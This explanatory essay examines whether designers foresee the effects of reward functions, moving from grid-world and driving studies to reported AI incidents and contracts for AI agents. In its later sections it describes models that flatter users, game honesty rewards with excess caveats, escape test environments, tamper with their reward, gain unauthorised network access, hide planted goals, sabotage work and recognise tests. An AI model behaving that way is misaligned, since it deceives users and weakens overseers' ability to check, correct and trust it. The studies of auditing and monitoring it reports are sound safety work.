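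Expertise seems to offer limited protection against short-sighted reward design. The 30 experts in Booth and colleagues' study presumably all knew the textbook definition of return, but most didn't use it when they chose reward values. Booth and colleagues point to research from 2015 in which people with no training in the field showed the same short-sightedness when they taught an agent by giving it rewards as they watched.

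*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the same fault as a confusion between what people want and what helps them get it. Water matters in the grid only because a thirsty agent can't eat. Rewarding the agent directly for reaching water is dangerous when it cannot reach the real goal often and can stay at the water indefinitely. Both conditions hold on the far map.

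Marklund and colleagues give an example with a starting state, a halfway state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the start. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and it takes 100 steps on average to get from the start to the halfway state. A full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer then tries to encourage progress by setting the halfway state's reward to 1 instead of the true −1. The agent can now earn 1 per step by staying there, far more than it gets from completing circuits, but under the true reward this is the worst possible behaviour. They prove that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same result when the goal's reward is large enough and the halfway state takes long enough to reach.

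Learning a reward function from people's choices, a common alternative to writing one, can reproduce the fault. A person comparing two short clips of the agent will tend to prefer the one that ends at the water, because eating comes next. If the learning method assumes that people judge only what happens within the clip, the learned function will reward being at the water for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues show that, with very short clips and enough data, the method assigns each state a reward that actually measures how promising the state is.

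### Foreseeing what training will find

A designer who has worked out the optimal policy still has to consider whether the agent will learn it. To test this, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same grid under different settings, then ranked the functions by how well fed the agents were. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated. Their correlation was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

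The choice of algorithm mattered as much. One participant's reward function kept agents fed for an average of about 139,000 of a million training steps with one standard algorithm and about 15,000 with another, in 30 runs of each. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked on the easiest map, 15 had passed over an earlier version that did far better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm. They had tuned the reward to the learner they were using. As in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments with honesty, knowing the payoffs was not enough to predict the result.

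### Novices who chose the right video

A later study, *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), looks much more encouraging. It showed 15 people recruited online a table of rewards and three videos, and asked which video showed the behaviour that the rewards would produce. Each person did this for three tasks: a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving taxi that had to keep its battery charged. They chose correctly 91 per cent of the time, where guessing would have given 33 per cent. Most of them had never taken a course in AI.

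Rani's participants had an easier task than Booth's, so the results don't show that novices understand rewards better than experts. Booth's participants had to invent a reward function and anticipate everything an agent might do with it on any map. Rani's only had to pick the right one of three finished behaviours, which they could do by adding up the rewards for each and choosing the largest total. They didn't have to imagine an agent standing at the water, because the videos they were shown included the correct behaviour.

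The tasks also left out loops, which caused most of the trouble in the grid. Rani and colleagues note that agents could not get stuck in them. Judging each state by its own reward does much less harm when an agent can't collect a small reward for ever by repeating an action. The tasks were also simple in that actions always had the same result and there were only six or seven facts to keep track of. Finally, the reward tables were correct and written to produce sensible behaviour, so a participant who ignored the numbers and chose the video in which the robot did its job might also have scored well.

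Rani and colleagues asked another 15 people to write rewards that would produce a behaviour they had seen on video, and only 47 per cent of those rewards were right. The figure for Booth's experts on the hardest map was also 47 per cent, but this is a coincidence, since the tasks and standards were different. About two-thirds of the rewards were right in two later versions, one with clearer videos and the other with a simpler form of reward. Recognising the behaviour that a reward would produce seems much easier than writing a reward that would produce it, although different people did the two tasks.

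Northern Ireland's officials, too, could probably have said, if asked, whether the subsidy would pay for heating an empty shed. Some tools for choosing rewards show designers behaviours they hadn't thought of, which brings the harder task of anticipating behaviours closer to the easier one of judging whether a given behaviour would be rewarded.

### How many crashes does a reward accept?

Published reward functions for serious tasks contain similar errors. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Nine of the papers gave enough detail to estimate the return from three imaginary trips: one in which the car stays parked, one in which it reaches its destination, and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a trip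 that is certain to end in a crash, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher estimated return than staying parked.

The reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka used for driving through a roundabout gives the car up to 5 points for its speed, ten times a second, and takes away 10 points for a collision. A crash therefore takes away only about as much as the car can earn in a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that driving for 12.5 seconds and then crashing earns about 600 points, while staying parked until time runs out loses 50. The collision penalty is small compared with the hundreds of points the car can earn before crashing, though it may look heavy beside a single reward of 5.

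The other two reward functions did prefer a parked car to a certain crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. They looked for the success rate *p* at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Isele and colleagues had trained a car to cross an intersection. It earned 1 for getting across, lost 10 for a collision, and lost 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passed. A successful crossing takes about four seconds and so returns 0.8. Crashing halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. Putting these into the equation gives

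$$p=\frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)}\approx 0.835$$

So a car that crashes in one attempt out of seven scores higher than a car that never goes. The collision penalty is lenient, but it takes this calculation to see that, because the penalty is ten times the reward for crossing.

Knox and colleagues converted the results into kilometres driven per crash. None of the nine reward functions, one of which was for a racing game, required safer driving than the researchers would expect from a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest allowed a crash about every kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate they estimated for the drunk teenager.

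The researchers who wrote these rewards had a reason to keep the penalty for crashing small. A car that has only started to learn crashes constantly, and if each crash is penalized heavily, it does best by never moving. Knox and colleagues accept that this is a problem, but they suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, so that the final reward still matches what people want. Some of the designers may also have known how much risk their rewards allowed and not minded, since no one gets hurt in a simulator. Knox and colleagues did not ask them to predict anything, so these rewards are weaker evidence about foresight than the grid experiment.

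Trial and error tends to miss some flaws in a reward function. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them until the trained car drove acceptably. That process would catch a reward that led the car to drive in circles to collect points. It is much less likely to catch one that tolerates too many crashes, because the designer can always blame the crashes on insufficient training. A high return despite frequent crashes would show that the reward is at fault, but most of the papers reported how well the car drove without reporting its return.

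### Treating a written reward as evidence

If designers can't foresee everything their rewards will produce, perhaps agents shouldn't take those rewards literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this approach, called inverse reward design, with their example of the robot and the lava. The designer's reward function led to good behaviour in the settings she had in mind. The robot should treat this as evidence about what she wanted and be unsure about settings she never considered.

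Let *r*\* be the reward function that the designer really has in mind and *r̃* the one she writes down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a given *r̃* if it works well in the setting she is thinking of:

$$P(\tilde r\mid r^{*})\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,V(r^{*},\tilde r)\big)$$

Here *V* is the amount of *r*\* that an agent earns in that setting by trying to maximise *r̃*, and β represents how competent the robot assumes the designer is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer, from the reward it was given, which rewards she might have meant. Any two possible rewards that call for the same behaviour in the designer's setting remain about equally plausible.

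The grid can show what difference this makes. Suppose the robot knows that its designer had only the near map in mind. She may have meant her four numbers literally, or she may have meant "1 when fed, 0 when hungry". Both call for trips to the food on the near map, so the robot can't tell which she meant. On the far map they disagree:

| On the far map | If she meant the four numbers | If she meant "fed or not" | Worst case |
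|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the water | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Make trips for food | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A robot that takes the numbers literally stays at the water, while one that guards against the worst case makes the trips, as the designer would have wanted. This example again uses the simplified count, and the comparison works because both rewards have the same maximum of 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the choice of a common reference point substantially affected their results.

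In the inverse reward design experiments, the designer's training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that followed the written reward often drove into the lava. Those that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case largely avoided it, even when their sensors had no category for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the written reward depended on first sorting all terrain into the designer's three known types. For robots that followed the written reward, the problem was that the sorting was fairly likely to label at least one patch of lava as the target. Robots that used inverse reward design had a harder inference to make, because they had to find a weighted sum of the raw sensor readings that matched behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, and also work out how uncertain that sum was.

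The method makes a robot avoid whatever its designer didn't consider, including good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They suggest that the robot could ask the designer about unfamiliar cases, which only helps if she can answer. Their version also requires the robot to solve the planning problem many times, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can already measure.

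A more serious problem is that inverse reward design assumes the designer did well in the setting she had in mind. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for the method, and at least 11 of their 30 participants wrote a reward function that worked on the easiest map and failed on the hardest. But five participants wrote reward functions that failed even on the easiest map. A robot that assumed those functions worked there would draw the wrong conclusion about what the participants wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic errors, and the habit of ranking states one at a time is such an error.

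### When language models write the rewards

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) reports that experts still commonly used trial and error, and proposes a more orderly procedure. The designer starts from a description of the task and lists what ultimately matters, then chooses a small set of measurable outcomes that capture it, and sets their weights by asking people which results they prefer. This would discourage a bonus for standing at the water, because being there does not ultimately matter.

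Other researchers still use trial and error but have language models do it. A model reads a description of the task, often along with the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains an agent on each, measures how well the agents do, and gives the results to the model. The model then revises the best program, and the cycle repeats. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six published systems of this kind on simulated robots. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote all the reward functions. Most of the systems trained 40 agents in each search.

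These systems often produce rewards that outperform human-written ones, but they appear to do it by trying several candidates rather than by predicting which will work. In one round of a task in which a robot arm presses a button, the language model wrote eight reward functions. All eight passed the initial checks, and the system tried them all. The best led to an agent that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst to one that never succeeded. If the model could have predicted which was best, it would have had little reason to write the other seven.

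Reading a reward function carefully might not have helped much either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures how far each reward was from the one supplied with the simulator, ignoring differences that don't affect the optimal policy. On two sets of tasks, this distance was almost uncorrelated with the trained agents' scores (−0.08 and 0.08). The rewards also didn't generally get closer to the simulator's own as the search went on, even as the agents improved.

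The researchers were not much better at predicting what would improve the search process. They tested 30 design choices, some from earlier papers and some of their own, such as showing the model the simulator's source code or giving it tips on reward engineering. Only four clearly helped, and one of those was keeping the version of the agent that scored highest during training, even if the agent later got worse.

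A system that selects by results needs a good measure of results, and people have to supply that too. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and judged whether each had done the task and whether it had done so naturally. This was a small study with raters who knew the project, but some of their judgements are hard to dispute. On a benchmark where a humanoid robot has to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75 per cent of the available score, and the raters found the movement of all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two control programs by hand to see what other movements would score well. One made the robot hop along facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both scored about as well as the trained agents.

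In another task, a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One agent scored well on the benchmark even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Someone checking the video could easily have missed this, because force is hard to see.

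## What have AI developers failed to foresee in their own reward signals?

The participants in Booth and colleagues' grid experiment chose four numbers, and a computer could work out exactly what behavior those numbers rewarded. The reward for a chatbot has many more parts. Different teams may build and revise them at different times, and some are large neural networks, so nobody can calculate which behavior would earn the most reward overall. Most of the evidence about developers' foresight comes from reports they published after something had gone wrong. Like the inquiry into Northern Ireland's heat subsidy, these reports can explain a mistake but can't show how often developers avoid one.

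### How the reward is put together

A developer first trains a language model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and each update makes higher-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the company's scoring criteria: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published guidelines), and whether users like it.

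Where an answer is simply right or wrong, an automatic check can score it, for example by running a program's tests. Helpfulness is a matter of judgement, so developers commonly train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. A standard method fits the scores *r* of responses A and B to people's choices with the formula

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

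If 73 per cent of people prefer response A to response B, the reward model should score A about 1 point higher. The model also scores responses that nobody has compared, by extending the patterns it found in people's choices. If people tended to pick the more confident answer without realising it, confidence becomes part of the reward.

Developers write grading criteria, such as "admits when the evidence is weak", for qualities that people can put into words, and another language model applies these criteria. Users add a further signal when they click thumbs up or thumbs down on a response.

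In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum of these signals. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can answer frankly or flatter the user. In this invented example, the main signal combines every signal except user feedback.

| Signal | Weight | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| User feedback | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
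| **Total reward** | | **0.788** | **0.810** |

The main signal slightly favours the frank answer, and it supplies 94 per cent of that answer's reward and 89 per cent of the flattering answer's. Training will still favour flattery, because only the difference between the two answers' rewards matters, and the rest of the reward favours flattery by more. Judging each signal's influence by its share of the total would be a mistake much like ironing.

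The flattering answer scores higher here whenever user feedback has a weight above about 0.048. Suppose a cautious developer sets the weight at 0.04, and another team retrains the main signal, which shrinks its preference for the frank answer from 0.02 to 0.01. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead, because the frank answer now gains only 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0096 from the main signal and loses 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016 from user feedback. Each team could test its own change and find nothing wrong, even though the two changes together produce a flattering model.

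### An update that flattered its users

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the aim was to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please users.

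OpenAI's update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. That is plausible, but OpenAI did not report removing the changes one at a time to test their effects, so it's unclear how much the click-based signal contributed.

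Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases covered sycophancy, although the company's guidelines discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed this unease against the good results and released the update because users had liked it.

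The trial with users was unlikely to expose the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between responses, and how much they used the model. These mostly reflect user approval, which the new reward signal already measured, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the trial. Similarly, several checks of Northern Ireland's heat subsidy looked independent but relied on the same statement about fuel costs.

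By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was not behaving as expected. That night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block future releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

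Developers could easily guess that rewarding a model for thumbs-up clicks would encourage agreeable answers, but it was hard to know whether the main reward signal would still outweigh that effect after all the other changes, and they couldn't work this out from a list of the changes.

### Goblins

OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. The company had created a reward to encourage that personality's playful style. But in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other responses to the same problem.

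Staff first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in a check of verbal tics, which showed that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent. The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after the habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

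As mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions. A manager approving the reward might not have expected this, because it applied to so few responses. OpenAI also used some of its models' responses as examples for later training, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data.

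Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. If the reward had favoured slight exaggeration instead, that habit could have spread in the same way, and staff would have had no single word to search for.

### Faulty training tasks

Developers train models to use tools and complete long tasks in environments, each of which combines a task, the tools to do it and a way of scoring the result. In February 2026 Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview in such environments, partly with a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model kept gaming this reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It also addressed notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, a habit carried over from tasks that did. Anthropic noticed during training, went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and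 changed the environments before continuing.

By that spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Some flawed environments had stayed in training too long because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

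To find out what such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The model had therefore learned much more from the flawed tasks than how to cheat at them. However, Anthropic chose these environments for their flaws, and ordinary training would mix them with many sound ones.

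*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested exploited flawed task specifications, though Anthropic's Claude models did so least often. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially increased the rate.

Developers can also be mistaken about what information their rewards use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic tries to exclude it from the reward calculation, because scoring it could teach a model to conceal what it is doing. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error made the reasoning available to the reward calculation in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same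 error had affected two earlier models.

Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, argues that someone could probably have found the error by reading 100 random samples of what the reward function received. If 8 per cent of samples were faulty, the chance of including at least one would be over 99.9 per cent, though the reader would have to know what to look for. The same check would almost certainly have missed another error that affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the model's reasoning and checks whether the score changes. Neither check requires anyone to predict how a model will behave, and both are more like comparing the two prices that would have exposed the flaw in Northern Ireland's subsidy.

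### Failing to foresee and failing to detect

A developer who doesn't foresee a reward's effects may still detect them before release. Anthropic did not expect its honesty reward to produce so many caveats, but it found them during training and lost three days' work. OpenAI didn't detect the unexpected amount of flattery its update produced until after release.

A more serious failure of detection emerged in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In August it found a fourth case, involving an early version of another model. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a cybersecurity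 exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

Anthropic also looked for the cause in its training, having earlier suggested that flawed environments contributed to the incidents. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic found no single root cause for this biased reasoning, which had not become more common during reinforcement learning, so the environments did not seem to reward it directly. A developer may be unable to trace a behaviour to a reward even with hindsight and full access to the training data.

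### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting a problem to be found. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then challenged teams of human researchers to uncover the goal. People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so the company also built AI agents to do it many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the agents could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings.

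A single agent found the hidden goal in only 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. One weakness was that it tended to fixate on early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had used the same game while developing the agents. To succeed, the agents had to search the training data and inspect the model's internals.

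Auditors don't always do best with such access, however. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. AI auditors did best on these models with tools that tested them only from the outside. The best method probably depends on the behaviour and how it got into the model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly.

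The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged individual acts of sabotage, but these were hard to pick out among thousands of other conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. The auditor found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. Similarly, in British Columbia, the average loss per household hid the much larger losses of the confused households.

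This test was easy in some ways, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing and the auditor knew what kind of behaviour to look for. OpenAI's testers did not know what to look for when they tried the sycophantic update.

### Can measurement replace foresight?

An engineer could reply that nobody needs to foresee what a model will learn from a reward, because it's enough to train the model, measure what it does and repair any faults. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within about five days without needing to know exactly what had caused the problem.

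*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, provides some of the best evidence for this reply. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. Another model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate automated audit looked for new kinds.

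When Williams and colleagues audited past releases, they found a behavior that OpenAI had not been tracking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers call this calculator hacking and describe it as a new form of reward hacking. The audit would have revealed it before release without anyone having to imagine it first.

The simulations were also good at predicting whether known problems would get better or worse. Among kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, were correct in 7 of the 13. Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Calculator hacking,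 for example, was forecast to fall from 11 to 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but it rose to 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real computing environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

Rare failures are a harder problem. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. But if 500 million people each have one conversation a week, it will happen about 50 times a week. That rate may be acceptable if the failure is a strange metaphor, but not if one occurrence can cause a catastrophe.

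So measurement can replace foresight when a fault is common enough to appear in tests, somebody recognises it as a fault, and the developer can repair it before it does much harm. The goblins met these conditions reasonably well. The sycophancy was common and the update that caused it was reversible, but OpenAI's tests did not look for sycophancy, so the company still needed some foresight to decide what to measure.

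Measurement also works only if the model behaves in tests as it will in use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. It identified about 99 to 100 per cent of the conventional tests, but classified only about 5 per cent of real or simulated conversations as tests. This strongly supports their method, though a model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher reported that signs of such awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late stage of one training run. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that developers must design tests to allow for models that may recognise them and behave differently.

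Reinforcement learning may make test results less informative. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether models follow what they believe their grader rewards, even when the developer or user wants something else. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward one programming style and the developer prefers another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the copies' programming styles differed in the direction of what each had learned that graders reward, the model was following the grader.

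The researchers repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points in a training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, and their honesty depended more on the grader. In one test, the model had promised not to use a restricted tool but could not finish its task without it. Whether a late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or finishing the task. So a good score on an honesty test would be weak evidence of how such a model behaves when it expects a different reward.

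This also makes repair less certain. If developers penalise the misbehaviour they find, a model may learn only that graders dislike it, and continue when it expects no grader. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents repaired several kinds of misbehaviour, but the researchers did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking models during training, before they satisfy graders so well that tests can no longer distinguish them from models that share their developers' aims.

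## Can overseers foresee the effects of contracts with AI agents and of mechanisms designed by machine?

A business that uses an AI agent usually has no say in how the developer trained it, but it can set the terms for rewarding the agent's work. Suppose a company uses an AI agent for customer support. The company awards the agent 10 points for every ticket it closes and deducts 30 if the customer reopens the ticket. The agent can handle a ticket carefully, which takes 10 minutes and always solves the problem, or close it hastily, which takes 1 minute and leads a quarter of customers to reopen it.

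An overseer who considers this contract one ticket at a time will probably approve it. A careful closure earns 10 points and a hasty one earns 10 − ¼ × 30 = 2.5 on average, so care seems to earn four times as much. But in a 480-minute working day, the agent can close 48 tickets carefully or, if there are enough of them, 480 hastily. Careful work then earns 48 × 10 = 480 points a day, while rushing earns 480 × 2.5 = 1,200 and makes 120 customers come back. The overseer has made the same mistake as the reinforcement-learning experts who ranked states one at a time and overlooked how rewards add up.

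The best plan also depends on the length of the queue, which the contract doesn't mention.

| Tickets waiting | Plan that earns the most | Points per day |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | All careful | 480 |
| 100 | 42 careful, 58 hasty | 565 |
| 300 | 20 careful, 280 hasty | 900 |
| 480 or more | All hasty | 1,200 |

A trial in a quiet week would therefore show a careful agent, and the rushing would begin when the company got busy.

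A penalty above 36 points would fix this example, because a minute of hasty work would then earn less than the 1 point that a minute of careful work earns. But an agent that needed only 30 seconds for a hasty closure would still gain by rushing until the penalty passed 38. Above 40, hasty closures lose points on average, however fast the agent works. The agent could still reduce reopened tickets without solving anything, for example by persuading customers that nothing more can be done. If only a fifth of those customers came back, a hasty closure would earn 2 points even with a penalty of 40.

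### Paying for correct answers

AI services commonly charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) point out in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* that this rewards an agent for writing too much, overthinking easy problems and secretly using a cheaper model. They study a contract that gives the agent a share of what its answers are worth. The client sees how many answers are right, but not which model or how many tokens the agent used.

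In their theory, a model that spends *x* tokens gets a percentage *q* of answers right:

$$q(x)=M\,(1-e^{-kx})$$

Here *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and *k* measures how quickly extra tokens bring it there. If each percentage point is worth 1 unit to the client and the agent's share is α, the agent earns α*q*(*x*) − *cx*, where *c* is the cost of a token. It stops when another token would cost more than it brings in, which gives an accuracy of

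$$q=M\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\alpha}\right),\qquad \tau=\frac{c}{Mk}$$

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to real models working on mathematics problems. One pair was a small Llama model that could reach 50 per cent accuracy and a larger one that could reach 82 per cent but cost four times as much per token. Their fitted figures imply these results for the client.

| Agent's share | Model the agent chooses | Correct answers | Value left for the client |
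|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Small | 43% | 37 |
| 36% | Small | 47% | 30 |
| 37% | Large | 71% | 44 |

A client who offered 14 per cent and then tried slightly more or slightly less would do worse either way, and might reasonably conclude that 14 per cent was best. But the better contract offers a much higher percentage, just above the point where the agent switches to the large model.

To test whether agents would respond as predicted, Sreenivas and Larson let a learning algorithm choose the model and the number of tokens over 2,000 rounds. It generally switched models within about 10 to 15 per cent of the predicted share. With this pair of Llama models, it switched at about 41 per cent instead of the predicted 37. A client who trusted the formula and offered 37 per cent would have got the small model and kept about 30 units instead of the expected 44. Offering 41 per cent would have left the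 client about 42 units, so adding a safety margin would have reduced its share only slightly, but the client would have had to know that it needed one.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about language models that read a contract. The algorithm learned by trial and error, and the researchers gave it variables that matched the shape of the theoretical solution. When they asked a language model to make the same choices, it mostly picked the right model but not the right number of tokens. The contract also depends on knowing which answers are correct, and Sreenivas and Larson assume for most of their analysis that checking costs nothing.

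### When checking costs money

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies *adaptive contracts*, which are for work that is expensive to check closely. Before the agent starts, the client commits to a rule for when it will inspect the work closely and what it will pay the agent in each case. The client then makes a cheap, rough evaluation of the work and uses the rule to decide whether to pay for a closer inspection. Payments to the agent can't be negative, a standard assumption in contract theory called limited liability.

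The support agent shows why the rough evaluation is useful. Suppose the company can't fine the agent, so it pays 10 points for a closed ticket and nothing if an inspector finds that the agent rushed it. If the company inspects a fraction *f* of tickets, a minute of hasty work earns 10(1 − *f*) points and a minute of careful work earns 1. The company has to inspect 90 per cent of tickets to remove the advantage of rushing. Suppose an automatic check then flags every hasty closure and mistakenly flags a tenth of careful ones. The company now has to inspect only 90 per cent of the flagged tickets, which is 9 per cent of all tickets if the agent responds by working carefully.

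This saving lasts only while the automatic check catches hasty work. If an agent learned to make hasty replies look thorough, the check would not flag them, the company would not inspect them, and its records would show very few problems.

### Does the agent respond to pay?

All these contracts assume that the agent wants what the client is offering. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to treat an AI agent as maximising its payment minus its costs, since the companies that provide agents want profits and may build or train their agents accordingly. It acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with its provider. The model that answers the support tickets may be indifferent to points, but the company that runs it may notice that shorter conversations bring in more money and change the model's instructions. An overseer who tested only the model would miss the effect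 of the payments on the company.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) uses an elasticity to measure how much an agent's behaviour changes when its contract changes. An elasticity near zero means that the contract isn't working as an incentive, however well it is designed.

The same framework covers personal agents that work for someone for weeks or longer, whereas earlier contract models for AI mostly describe single tasks. For these longer-term agents, the contract can also affect whether the agent keeps its memory, reputation and position, and the designer can influence how much weight the agent gives the future by making its identity last. A longer horizon could discourage the agent from doing careless work today, but it would also give the agent more reason to exploit a ratchet like the one in the warehouse.

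Some researchers also let an algorithm write the contract. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), the client is a learning system that offers several learning agents a share of the results and adjusts its offers as they respond. The overseer then has to approve terms that no person wrote, a situation researchers have examined most closely in auctions.

### Auctions designed by a neural network

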